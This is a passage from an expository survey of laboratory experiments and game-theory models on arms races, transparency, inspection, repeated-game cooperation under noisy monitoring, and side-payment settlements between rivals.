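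Khan tested the same theory in Birmingham with a computer as the provocateur. The computer was given one player's type and recommended arming if it was one of the two middle types and restraint if it was one of the two extreme types. The players knew this rule. Khan ran two versions with different payoffs, each with 40 players who received a recommendation and 40 who did not. Everyone played once. The theory predicted that the recommendations would persuade the more peaceful of the middle types to arm, raising the share of players who armed from 50% to 90% in the first version and from 50% to 80% in the second. Khan found no significant increase in either.

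With 40 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but an increase of the predicted size should have been obvious. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendations, or that mutual restraint stood out as the natural choice because it gave both players the same payoff. Together, the two experiments give little support to the idea that provocation works by revealing information, since the Mexican messages changed behavior without containing any, and the Birmingham recommendations had no clear effect even though they were designed to be informative.

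### Friendly messages without a deal

Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, tested whether a personal message could reduce conflict if players could not discuss their plans. British and immigrant students in Nottingham played the running contest for 20 rounds, changing opponents each round. The prize was 200 pence and the equilibrium bid was 50. In some treatments, players learned whether their opponent was British or an immigrant. In some, they could also send one of three preset statements about themselves, such as "I am a person who values family", or send nothing.

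| | Average bid without messages | Average bid with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's identity hidden | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| Opponent's identity known | 76.7 | 82.0 |

Neither messages nor identities significantly changed the average bid, but messages seemed to affect how bids changed over time. When identities were hidden, bids fell by about 17 pence between the first ten rounds and the last ten without messages, but by only 6 pence with them. When identities were known, messages had no significant effect on the decline. Bhaumik and colleagues suggest that players may not have known what to make of a vague statement from a stranger.

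This slowdown is tentative evidence that messages can do harm. It appeared in only one of the two comparisons, and the statistical test clusters the data only by individual, even though players in the same session could influence each other's bids. The lack of benefit is easier to explain, because the experimenters chose statements that players could not use to arrange a deal, and an opponent's message had no significant effect on a player's bid. Players who sent a message about family or friends bid about 5 pence more in those rounds than they otherwise would have.

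## What happens when rivals can see each other's strength

In the experiment that most directly compared showing players a rival's arsenal with hiding it, pairs who could see each other's weapons were over four times as likely to end in an attack. One might instead expect openness to stop an arms race, because if rivals arm out of fear of what the other may have, seeing the other's arsenal should reassure them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on the economics of conflict, describes a large body of research that attributes conflict to imperfect information, including uncertainty about a competitor's capabilities.

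### The rocket experiment

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery. The player could then buy one "rocket" for AU$1 and could strike the other player for AU$1.50. Rockets accumulated, and each became usable in the round after purchase. The last round offered only the chance to strike. The instructions avoided military language, calling rockets "tokens" and a strike "deactivation".

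The effect of a strike depended on who had more rockets. If the striker had more, the rival lost all its past lottery earnings, 90% of its future lottery earnings and its ability to strike. If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered these losses. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered them, as in the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, under which any attacker can expect a devastating reply.

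A strike cost money and captured nothing, so nobody could profit from one directly. Standard game theory therefore predicts no strikes and no rockets. A player who cares only about money won't pay AU$1.50 to strike in round 13. Both players can foresee this in round 12, so neither needs another rocket for protection. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, whether arsenals are visible or hidden.

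The prediction leaves out fear. A player who suspects the other might strike anyway has a reason to arm, and a player who has pulled ahead has a reason to strike before the other catches up. Abbink and colleagues built on an earlier game by Abbink and de Haan, in which players could not buy rockets and whoever struck first was safe. In that earlier game, fear led up to 80% of players to strike.

| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average rocket spending per player (AU$) | The same, in pairs without a strike |
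|---|---|---|---|
| Visible arsenals | 13 of 29 | 7.22 | 10.38 |
| Hidden arsenals | 3 of 29 | 7.60 | 7.96 |
| Visible, with a half-rocket head start for one player | 21 of 30 | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| Visible, with the head start and trade | 7 of 26 | 3.27 | 3.63 |

Players who could see their rival's arsenal knew when a strike was safe. One player got ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and nobody struck. With hidden arsenals, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, but the leaders didn't know they were ahead and none of them struck. Even a player who had bought a rocket every round could not rule out a tie, and striking in a tie meant ruin for both. Two players took that risk, in rounds 6 and 7, and destroyed themselves along with their rivals. The only other strike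 with hidden arsenals came in round 1, and the player who made it later described it as a mistake.

A visible lead also made striking look cheaper than continuing the race. A player who was one rocket ahead in round 2 might have to buy 11 more at AU$1 each to stay ahead of a determined rival, but could end the race immediately by striking for AU$1.50. Six of the 13 strikes came in round 2.

Hiding the arsenals prevented most strikes but not the arms race. A rocket can't frighten a rival who doesn't know about it, but it still works as insurance, because a player with more rockets survives an attack. Of the players who bought rockets in these two versions, 82% said afterwards that they wanted protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. People may be reluctant to admit planning an attack, but the nearly equal spending in the two versions also suggests that insurance was the main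 motive.

Secrecy probably kept the peace only because players thought their rival might be well armed, and many rivals were well armed. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compare a model in which governments can develop nuclear weapons secretly with one in which outsiders can verify what they do. They find that deterring an enemy through doubt is efficient only under limited conditions, meaning that no alternative would help one side without hurting the other. Otherwise, the same doubt leads to arming and conflict.

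### Why the spending figures are hard to compare

Among pairs without a strike, players spent significantly more on average when arsenals were visible, AU$10.38 against AU$7.96. This gap could have appeared even if visibility had no effect on anyone's wish to arm, because the two averages cover different kinds of pairs. When arsenals were visible, a pair in which one player fell behind usually ended in a strike and so was excluded from the average. Of the 16 pairs that remained, 12 had bought a rocket every round, at a cost of AU$12 per player. When arsenals were hidden, pairs with one weakly armed player avoided a strike and lowered the average.

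Averaging spending over all pairs introduces the opposite error, because a strike cuts the race short. The reported averages imply that players in the 13 visible pairs with a strike spent only about AU$3.30 each, and some of them would presumably have kept buying. Abbink and colleagues treat the higher spending in peaceful pairs as suggestive for similar reasons. First-round purchases would be fairer to compare, since no strike could have interrupted them. The difference in strikes does not have this problem, because it includes every pair.

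### A head start, and something to lose

In the third version, one player began with half a rocket. Players could buy only whole rockets, so the two arsenals could never be equal and somebody could always strike safely. Strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs, compared with 13 of 29 without a head start, though the evidence for an increase is borderline (p = 0.05). Nine of the players with the head start struck in the first round and eight struck later. In the other four pairs with a strike, the player who began behind overtook the other and then struck.

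Large leads seemed safer than small ones, though the evidence is limited. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket, but nine of those 15 were in the first round, when no other gap was possible. There is still good reason to expect a large lead to have a calming effect, because a leader who buys a rocket in round 1 can see whether the rival does the same and hold back if not. This costs AU$1, less than a strike, but works only if the leader can see the rival's arsenal. The experiment had no version that combined a head start with hidden arsenals, so it can't show whether secrecy would have protected the weaker player.

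The fourth version kept the head start and gave each pair a minute per round to divide AU$7 by moving cursors on a screen. If their demands fitted within the total, each player received what they had asked for instead of the lottery payoff. A strike ended the bargaining for good. The number of pairs with a strike fell to 7 of 26, although spending on rockets hardly changed. About 89% of the bargaining in peaceful pairs ended in an equal split, which paid each player AU$3.50, more than the best lottery result. Striking now meant losing this income, but players may also have come to trust someone with whom they reached a fair agreement every round, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

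In all four versions, players could not talk, promise to stop buying rockets or dismantle the ones they had, so they had no agreement to check. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing a rival's strength, rather than the effect of checking whether a rival is keeping a promise. Its results do not imply that inspecting a disarmament agreement would make war more likely.

### Seeing what rivals spend in a contest

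Players in the running contest cannot destroy each other, so seeing a rival's effort doesn't reveal an easy target, but it may help them learn. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013), 123 students in Nottingham competed in fixed groups of three for a prize of 1,000 points in each of 60 rounds. In equilibrium, each player would spend about 222 points per round. After each round, some players learned only their own earnings, while others also saw what each rival had spent and earned. In some groups a lottery decided who won the whole prize, and in others the players shared it in proportion to their spending. The table shows average group spending in the last 30 rounds, as a percentage of the equilibrium amount.

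| How players divided the prize | Saw only their own earnings | Also saw rivals' spending and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 166% | 113% |
| Proportional shares | 98% | 119% |

Information had opposite effects in the two contests because players learned different things from it. Lottery players who learn only whether they won cannot work out what the others spent, so they cannot find the best reply. In the last 30 rounds, these groups spent an average of 1,110 points on a prize worth 1,000, and most players would have done better to spend nothing. Players who could see their rivals' spending tended to move towards the best reply to it, which reduced the waste.

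When players shared the prize, they could already calculate their rivals' total spending from their own share. The extra information let them copy whoever had earned most, usually the biggest spender. Suppose two players share the prize of 100 in the running example, and one spends 30 while the other spends 20. After costs, the bigger spender keeps 30 of the 60 they receive, and the smaller spender keeps 20 of the 40 they receive. If the smaller spender sees the higher earnings and copies the bigger spender, both spend 30 and each keeps 20, which is less than the 30 each would have kept if both had spent 20.

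Full information did not lead players to cooperate. Fallucchi and colleagues found no evidence of collusion in the shared contests and little in the lotteries, and average spending stayed above the equilibrium in both. By contrast, the Konstanz pairs who could chat spent about an eighth of the equilibrium amount, although cooperation is easier with two players than with three. Full information can help players correct a mistaken view of how to compete, but if they have not agreed to hold back, they may only become better competitors.

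Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016), in *Facing Your Opponents*, found that showing players their rivals' effort had no effect on total spending. Groups of four competed for 20 rounds and spent 194% of the equilibrium amount without this information and 189% with it, though the information made players' spending more alike. Fallucchi and colleagues suspect that 20 rounds were too few to show an effect, since the difference between their own lottery groups was not statistically significant over the first 20 rounds either. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Mago and colleagues also found that showing players photographs of their opponents reduced waste, and they suggest that seeing a face makes a rival feel less distant.

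### Players who could choose secrecy

Players hid most of their spending when they had the choice, even though open lottery contests appear to waste less. Fallucchi and colleagues let ten more groups buy public tokens, which their rivals would see, or private ones, which they would not. Both kinds cost the same and improved the odds equally. Private tokens made up about 70% of spending in the first 30 rounds and 88% in the last 30. Total spending in the later rounds was 179% of the equilibrium amount, similar to that in the groups where the experimenters had hidden all spending.

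The players' preference for secrecy hurt them as a group, but an individual player had little to gain from disclosure. Players could prove that they had bought many tokens by buying public ones, but they could not prove that they had bought few, because a player with no public tokens might have hundreds of private ones. The game gave players no way to check each other's private purchases, so they could not verify an offer of restraint.

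### Disarmament games with inspection

Psychologists at the University of Michigan had built games with such a check in the 1960s. In the basic game, which Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues (1965) describe in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, each player had 20 tokens and chose how many to turn over. Half of the pairs saw a missile on one side of each token and a factory on the other, while the rest saw only colors. Turning a missile into a factory cost its owner one unit of money and gave the rival two:

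Player's payoff = 2 × rival's factories − player's own factories

Two players who disarmed completely earned 20 each, and two who kept all their missiles earned nothing. A player who disarmed alone lost 20, while the armed rival gained 40. The game was a prisoner's dilemma with many possible degrees of disarmament.

The 64 pairs played 55 rounds without talking, and learned after each round what their partner had done. By the last five rounds, 26 pairs had almost completely disarmed, 17 had kept nearly all their missiles and 21 were somewhere between. Seeing a partner's past choices evidently didn't ensure disarmament, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helped, because every pair received the same information. Personality tests were little help in predicting which pairs would disarm. One student who campaigned for disarmament kept rearming at his partner's expense, and explained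 that the chance to make a large profit was too great.

Pilisuk and colleagues point out that experimenters can easily add inspection to this game, citing *Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964). *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) reports results from versions in which a player could ask to see the other's arms before the move that determined the payoffs, and the other player could refuse. Some versions also allowed a surprise attack.

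Inspection let players communicate their intentions, but some used it to deceive. The timing may have helped them, since a player who looked peaceful during an inspection could still move afterwards. Players also attacked out of fear when they had almost no chance of success. By contrast, the students in the rocket experiment rarely attacked unless they knew they were ahead, so hiding arsenals may not restrain frightened people in every game.

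Consistent behavior from the other side worked better. When Pilisuk secretly replaced one player with a program that either copied the human player's moves or made conciliatory ones, the human moved markedly towards disarmament. A player could learn from a series of moves that the other side would answer restraint with restraint, which they could not learn from a single inspection.

### Why a government might refuse inspection

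A player who refuses an inspection may be planning to cheat, but an honest player can also have a good reason to refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why two states rarely negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the weapons. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security.

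The argument is that a deal is possible only if the inspected side can safely allow as much transparency as the inspecting side needs. If a rival needs to see inside every base to rule out cheating, but those visits would also show it how to destroy the bases, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. They may then race even though both would honor an agreement.

Suppose two players in the rocket game promise to buy no rockets, and the screen shows each of them every round that the other has none. One player secretly buys a rocket in round 3. It appears on the screen and is ready to use in round 4, but anything the honest player buys in response will not work until round 5, so the cheater can strike in round 4 without risk. Although the monitoring is completely accurate, it lets the cheater see that a single rocket is enough and reveals the threat too late for the victim to respond.

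In actual arms control, the information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center seminar summary *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal would have done this on a large scale by letting the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes it as a likely intelligence windfall for the Americans at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding the country's relative weakness. The Soviet government therefore had a reason to refuse even if it intended to honor a disarmament agreement.

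Some agreements are still possible despite the trade-off. It matters less if inspectors can check a promise without learning much else, or if the inspected side could survive an attack even after revealing everything. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, so the problem is not confined to a strong state inspecting a weak one.

Revealing weakness can even make a state safer, depending on why its rival might attack. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser model a nation that may be building a nuclear bomb and an enemy that could destroy its facilities. If the nation has no bomb, it can avoid an attack by allowing an inspection, which removes the enemy's reason to strike. If it refuses, the enemy must rely on imperfect intelligence to decide whether to strike. An empty arsenal did not protect a player in the rocket game, because the rival could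 strike safely and the player could start buying rockets again in the next round.

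## Repeated play and delayed or faulty detection

A successful strike in the rocket game left the victim unable to retaliate. Cheating in a contest costs the victim only money, so the victim can retaliate if there is another round. The threat of retaliation can sustain a pact without a court if another round is likely enough and the victim notices the cheating.

### How long a future a pact needs

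Suppose two players in the running contest agree to spend 5 each, and each follows a simple rule: keep to the pact until the other player breaks it, then spend 25 in every later round. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. If δ is the continuation probability, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a player in a pact that nobody breaks expects to earn 45/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats at once earns 60.3 in the first round and 25 in each round after that, which comes to 60.3 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if

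δ ≥ (60.3 − 45)/(60.3 − 25) ≈ 0.43

A game with a 43% chance of another round lasts less than two rounds on average, so even a short future can be enough to sustain a pact. More ambitious pacts need a higher chance of another round, with a threshold of 20% for a pact to spend 15, 31% for a pact to spend 10 and 67% for total disarmament.

These figures assume that the victim discovers the cheating as soon as the round ends. Suppose instead that the cheater earns 60.3 for k rounds before the victim finds out and the race resumes. Compared with keeping the pact, the cheater gains 15.3 in each of the first k rounds and loses 20 in each later one. The game gets past round k with probability δᵏ, so cheating does not pay if

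15.3 × (1 − δᵏ) ≤ 20 × δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.43

The table shows the continuation probability that each pact needs.

| Rounds of cheating before the race resumes | Pact to spend 5 | Pact to spend 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Rivals who cannot speed up detection can settle for a pact that allows more spending. If the continuation probability is 0.70 and cheating takes three rounds to discover, a pact to spend 5 fails but a pact to spend 10 can hold. Each player then earns 40 a round instead of 45, which is still much better than 25.

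The calculation also assumes that players care only about expected winnings, know the continuation probability, and believe the other will carry out the threat. That last belief may be mistaken, because both players would gain by making a new pact after a betrayal, and a cheater who expects quick forgiveness has less to fear. But the race that follows a betrayal may be worse than the theory predicts. If both players spent 43, as in a typical laboratory contest, each would earn only 7 a round and the basic threshold would fall from 0.43 to 0.29. The game must also have no round that both players know is the last. Otherwise backward reasoning, as in the rocket game, would lead both to race from the start. Finally, cheating must do no lasting damage, since a longer future can make conflict more likely when one victory permanently weakens the rival.

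### Why a possible pact may still fail

When the continuation probability is above the threshold, restraint is an equilibrium, but so is racing in every round. To find out which equilibrium people reach, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Most participants played several repeated games, each with a new partner. The table shows the first-round cooperation rates that their regressions predict for one set of payoffs.

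| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of future rounds makes a large difference to experienced players but little to beginners. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s had people play only one repeated game in each treatment, which is probably why they found weak effects.

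Theory also predicts roughly where cooperation will occur. By the fifteenth game, 53% of players opened with cooperation in treatments where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17% where it could not. Some treatments that met this condition still produced almost no cooperation. In one of them, a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained. The basic equilibrium condition does not include this loss, because it is calculated for a player whose partner intends to cooperate.

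Whether holding back is worthwhile depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate. Take the version of the contest in which each player can choose only 5 (holding back) or 25 (arming), and a player who holds back against an armed rival earns 11.7. Suppose the partner either follows the grim trigger or arms in every round. Once the continuation probability exceeds the basic threshold, which is 0.40 in this version, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where holding back is the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to do the same. Just above the threshold, a player must be almost certain that the partner will follow the grim trigger. The required likelihood falls to 67% at a continuation probability of 0.5, 22% at 0.75 and 7% at 0.9.

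Researchers often test whether cooperation is "risk dominant", meaning worthwhile against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the two-choice contest, cooperation becomes risk dominant at a continuation probability of about 0.57. Across the pooled experiments, 63% of experienced players opened with cooperation when it was risk dominant and 20% when it was not. But risk dominance does not guarantee high rates of cooperation, which Dal Bó and Fréchette found only where players needed very little confidence in their partners.

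Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation with a new partner if their previous partner had done so. A small initial difference in trust between two groups can therefore grow, as may have happened with the stag hunt players in Barcelona and Manchester.

Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to punish. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, players in groups of six or 14 changed partners every round and saw what each partner did, but not who the partner was. Cooperation fell to about the level expected in a game played once, while pairs who stayed together cooperated much more. In theory, the players who changed partners could also have kept cooperating, because a betrayed player would defect against the next partner, who would do the same, until the defections reached the original cheater.

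### How pairs got from fighting to peace

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, used a game closer to an arms race than the prisoner's dilemma, which gives players only two choices. Each of two players divided an endowment between fighting and earning income. If neither spent anything on fighting, both kept everything. Otherwise a lottery weighted by their spending picked a winner, who decided how much of the loser's income to take. In equilibrium, each player would spend half the endowment on fighting. The 76 participants played ten rounds with changing opponents and ten with the same opponent, and the order varied between participants.

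With changing opponents, spending on fighting rose from 52% of the endowment in the first round to 72% in the tenth. Players who had been less likely to win than their opponent spent more in the next round, but players who had been more likely to win did not cut back, so each imbalance raised total spending.

Keeping the same opponent reduced average spending from 63% to 38%, but hardly any pair spent close to that average. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round and spent nearly as much as strangers did. The other 13 each had at least five peaceful rounds, and all of them were at peace from the fourth round until the last, when some fought again. Everyone knew there would be ten rounds, so players who cared only about money and reasoned backwards from the last round would never have made peace. A known ending evidently does not rule out restraint, although Dal Bó and Fréchette report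 that cooperation typically collapses near the end of such games.

Five of the 13 peaceful pairs were at peace from the start. The other eight fought at first and reached peace only after a round in which one player spent nothing on fighting. Spending nothing was a risky signal, because an opponent who spent anything would win for certain. Peace followed in the next round about a quarter of the time. The winner's response seemed to matter most. Peace followed in 44% of cases if the winner took relatively little of the loser's income and in 6% if the winner took more. These figures come from only 33 cases in 20 pairs, and winners who took little may have been more peaceful people to begin with.

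Lacomba and colleagues also ran two versions in which losers could destroy their own income to keep it from the winner. Strangers fought less when a loser could see the winner's demand before deciding how much to destroy, since winning became less profitable. But the share of fixed pairs that made peace did not differ significantly across the three games, and heavy destruction did not make peace more likely in the next round. Destroying income shows that a player is willing to punish, but it gives the winner little evidence about whether that player would accept peace.

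### When honest players look guilty

The players in these games saw immediately and exactly what their opponents had done. Outside the laboratory, a government might learn about a rival's weapons program years late, or get a prompt report that is wrong. Delay gives a cheater more time to benefit from cheating, and errors can lead governments to abandon an agreement that nobody has broken.

Suppose players in the running contest receive a report on each other after every round, and each report is wrong 10% of the time. If the continuation probability is 0.9 and the first bad report on either player restarts the race for good, two honest players' pact will collapse after about five rounds on average, if the game lasts that long. A formula in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015; journal version 2019) implies that they keep only 37% of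 the gains from the pact, so each would earn about 32 a round instead of 45.

Players can avoid many false alarms by waiting for two bad reports in a row before resuming the race. An honest player gets a bad report once every ten rounds on average, but gets two in a row only after about 110 rounds. But waiting has the same drawback as slow detection. Even if every report on a cheater were accurate, the cheater would have two profitable rounds before the race resumed, so the pact to spend 5 would need a continuation probability of 0.66. A cheater could also break the pact every other round and never get two bad reports in a row, unless an honest round was misreported.

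People become more patient when accidents are possible. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In most treatments, each choice had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. The table compares three error rates in the version with the largest gains from cooperation, in which a player gave up 2 points to give the partner 8.

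| Chance that a choice was reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Players who overlooked a partner's first defection | Players who returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small risk of accidents did not reduce cooperation, but a higher risk did. When the risk was small, players apparently gave each other the benefit of the doubt, and many said afterwards that they had. Players were also less patient when there was less to gain. When they gave up 2 points for their partner to receive only 3, no cooperative equilibrium existed, cooperation fell to 32% and defecting in every round was the most profitable strategy. In the versions with a cooperative equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according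 to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

One of the most common strategies was to retaliate only after two defections in a row, which a partner could exploit by defecting every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant number of players who did this. Such patience may therefore work partly because few people try to exploit it, and it might fail against an opponent who does.

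In that experiment, players saw each other's actions accurately but could misjudge the intention behind them. Aoyagi and colleagues instead let players choose freely but sometimes gave them a false report of their partner's choice. They assigned 206 people in New York to one of three treatments, all with a continuation probability of 0.9 and the same expected payoffs. In the first, players saw each other's real choices. In the other two, each report had a 10% chance of being wrong. In one of these, both players saw both reports. In the other, each player saw only the report on their partner and could not tell how their own choice had been reported. The table shows cooperation in the last four games of each session.

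| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real choices | 65% | 46% |
| Both reports, 10% of them wrong | 73% | 58% |
| Only the report on the partner, 10% of them wrong | 61% | 46% |

Private reports should be the hardest to use. A player who believes the partner is honest will assume a bad report is a mistake. Retaliating would look like cheating to the partner, who cannot see the report that provoked it, so the player does better to ignore the report. But if everybody ignores bad reports, players gain by cheating. Theorists have found equilibria that avoid this problem, but these require players to randomize in carefully calculated proportions. The students cooperated as often as those who saw their partners' real choices, with simpler habits such as waiting for two or three bad reports before retaliating. They were slower to return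 to cooperation than players with shared reports, perhaps because neither partner could tell whether the other thought the dispute was over.

Surprisingly, shared but faulty reports produced more cooperation than accurate information. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that players offset some of the damage from the errors by changing their strategies. The advantage may not be general. In an earlier experiment with a different type of signal, Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation and earnings fell as the errors grew. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the effect may depend on the form of the signal.

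Even patient players cannot sustain cooperation when their signals contain almost no information. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which Matsushima and Toyama gave players private reports that were right either 90% or 60% of the time. Players cooperated in 78% of first rounds with the better reports and 44% with the worse ones. The 44% rate is almost exactly what Dal Bó and Fréchette would predict for a one-round game with the same payoffs.

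A player in the running contest who sees only wins and losses is in a similar position. An honest partner spends 5 and wins half the time, while a cheater spends 17.4 and wins 78% of the time. Over three rounds, a player who retaliates after three straight losses would wrongly punish an honest partner one time in eight and catch a cheater slightly less than half the time. Seeing the partner's spending would remove the problem.

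All of these experiments gave players their reports, right or wrong, at the end of each round, so they test how accuracy affects cooperation but not how delay does. The claim that delay makes cooperation harder rests on the threshold calculation. In practice, accuracy and speed can conflict, because an inspector who takes longer to confirm a violation will make fewer false accusations but give a cheater more time to profit.

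### Explaining a mistake

A player whose accident endangers a pact can say it was an accident, but a cheater can say the same thing, so the explanation is cheap talk. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether such messages help by letting players tell each other which action they intended in a repeated game where actions sometimes went wrong. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. Communication increased cooperation when the gains from cooperating were large and reduced it when they were smaller.

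Arechar and colleagues conclude that talk promotes cooperation in these games only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. This fits Charness's finding that paper slips produced cooperation in a stag hunt but hardly any in a prisoner's dilemma. It is less clear why talk does harm when the gains from cooperating are smaller. Perhaps a player who announces one action and takes the other gives the partner a more specific reason to suspect a lie. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, also studied communication in noisy games of indefinite length.

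An explanation from a reliable source might work better than one from the suspect. Feinberg and Snyder, whose experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, occasionally replaced players' payoffs with the low payoff they would have received if their partner had betrayed them. Players cooperated 68% of the time when the experimenters revealed afterwards which payoffs they had changed, and 21% of the time when they did not. The experiment had only 16 participants, so the result is only suggestive.

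Price-fixing cartels face the same problem outside the laboratory, since no court will enforce their agreements and each firm can secretly undercut the others. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on cartels for products such as citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The members went to great lengths to share their sales figures rather than rely on private estimates and rivals' reassurances, and they used sales between firms to transfer profits. Levenstein and Suslow found that industry associations and joint sales agencies helped other cartels by collecting and sharing information.

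## Binding and non-binding settlements before a contest

Rivals can try to settle before either has spent anything, even if they may never meet again and so cannot threaten each other with future rounds. Experimenters study this by adding a stage before the contest. In one design, a player offers a payment to the other to stay out, who accepts or refuses. In another, both players decide whether to let a coin flip award the prize. If they fail to agree, or if the rules let one of them ignore the agreement, they fight the usual contest.

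### Paying a rival to stay out

In the running example, each player spends 25 and expects to earn 25. Suppose one player, the proposer, can offer the other, the responder, part of the prize before the contest. If accepting binds the responder to stay out, the responder does better by accepting any offer above 25 than by competing. A proposer who offers 26 should therefore avoid the contest and keep 74. Neither player spends anything on competing, but the proposer earns nearly three times as much as the responder.

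If the offer is non-binding, the responder can take the 26 and fight anyway, earning another 25 on average. A responder who cares only about money will always do this, and a proposer who foresees it will offer nothing. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) tested both predictions with 104 students in the United States. The prize was 60 francs, worth $2, so each player would spend 15 francs in equilibrium. Players changed partners in each of 30 rounds, and proposers and responders swapped roles halfway through. In the non-binding version, the responder decided at the same time whether to take the side-payment and whether to fight.

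| | No offers possible | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Contests avoided | none | 68% | 14% |
| Average spending per player in a contest | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Proposer's average earnings | 0.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Responder's average earnings | 0.7 | 20.1 | 14.0 |

Players who could not settle wasted nearly the whole prize. With binding offers, players kept most of it, and the two sides earned similar amounts because proposers offered far more than the predicted 15. But responders refused 175 of the 540 binding offers, almost a third, although in theory they should have refused almost none.

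Non-binding offers also helped, although the experiment is sometimes cited as evidence that they do not reduce conflict. Players avoided 78 of 540 contests, and their joint earnings rose from 1.4 francs to 18.7. Some of the 78 responders might have stayed out without payment, which the experiment could not test because players in the version without offers had no way to stay out. But the size of the offer mattered, with responders staying out 9% of the time when it was 20 or less, 33% when it was between 20 and 40, and 46% when it was higher.

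Proposers still lost money on generous offers. If a contest is worth C to the proposer, an offer of s breaks even only if the responder stays out with probability at least s/(60 − C). Contests in this version were worth about 6 francs on average, so an offer of 30 needed a 56% chance of success, far above the actual 33%. Non-binding payments prevented some contests, but only because some proposers were willing to make offers that lost money on average.

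The two kinds of offer also saved money in different ways. Kimbrough and Sheremeta attribute 87% of the gain from binding offers, but only 39% of the gain from non-binding offers, to avoided contests. They attribute the rest in each case to lower spending in the contests that went ahead. These shares are calculated by valuing each avoided contest at what players spent in the remaining contests of the same version. If avoided contests were instead valued at what contests cost when nobody could make an offer, they would account for nearly half of the gain from non-binding offers.

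The evidence that spending fell is also weaker than the evidence that the number of contests fell, and is statistically borderline (p = 0.07). Proposers who offered more spent less in the contest, perhaps because they really wanted peace or because they had set aside a fixed sum to cover both the offer and the contest. Neither explanation accounts for why responders who were offered nothing also spent less than players in the version without offers, about 24 or 25 francs compared with 29.

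Responders refused 43 of the 370 non-binding offers above zero, giving up about 9 francs on average, even though accepting the money carried no obligation. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that responders who intended to fight may have felt it dishonest to take the payment first, or may have wanted to show that a larger offer would have bought peace.

### A coin flip between unequal rivals

A coin flip gives each player an equal chance at the whole prize, so it suits prizes that players cannot divide. In the running example, it is worth 50 on average to each player, twice as much as fighting. But a player who is much stronger than the rival may do better by fighting.

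Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, worked out how much stronger. Suppose one player gets r times as many lottery tickets per franc as the other. In equilibrium both spend the same amount, so the stronger player wins with probability r/(1 + r). For a prize of 100, the stronger player expects to earn

100 × (r/(1 + r))²

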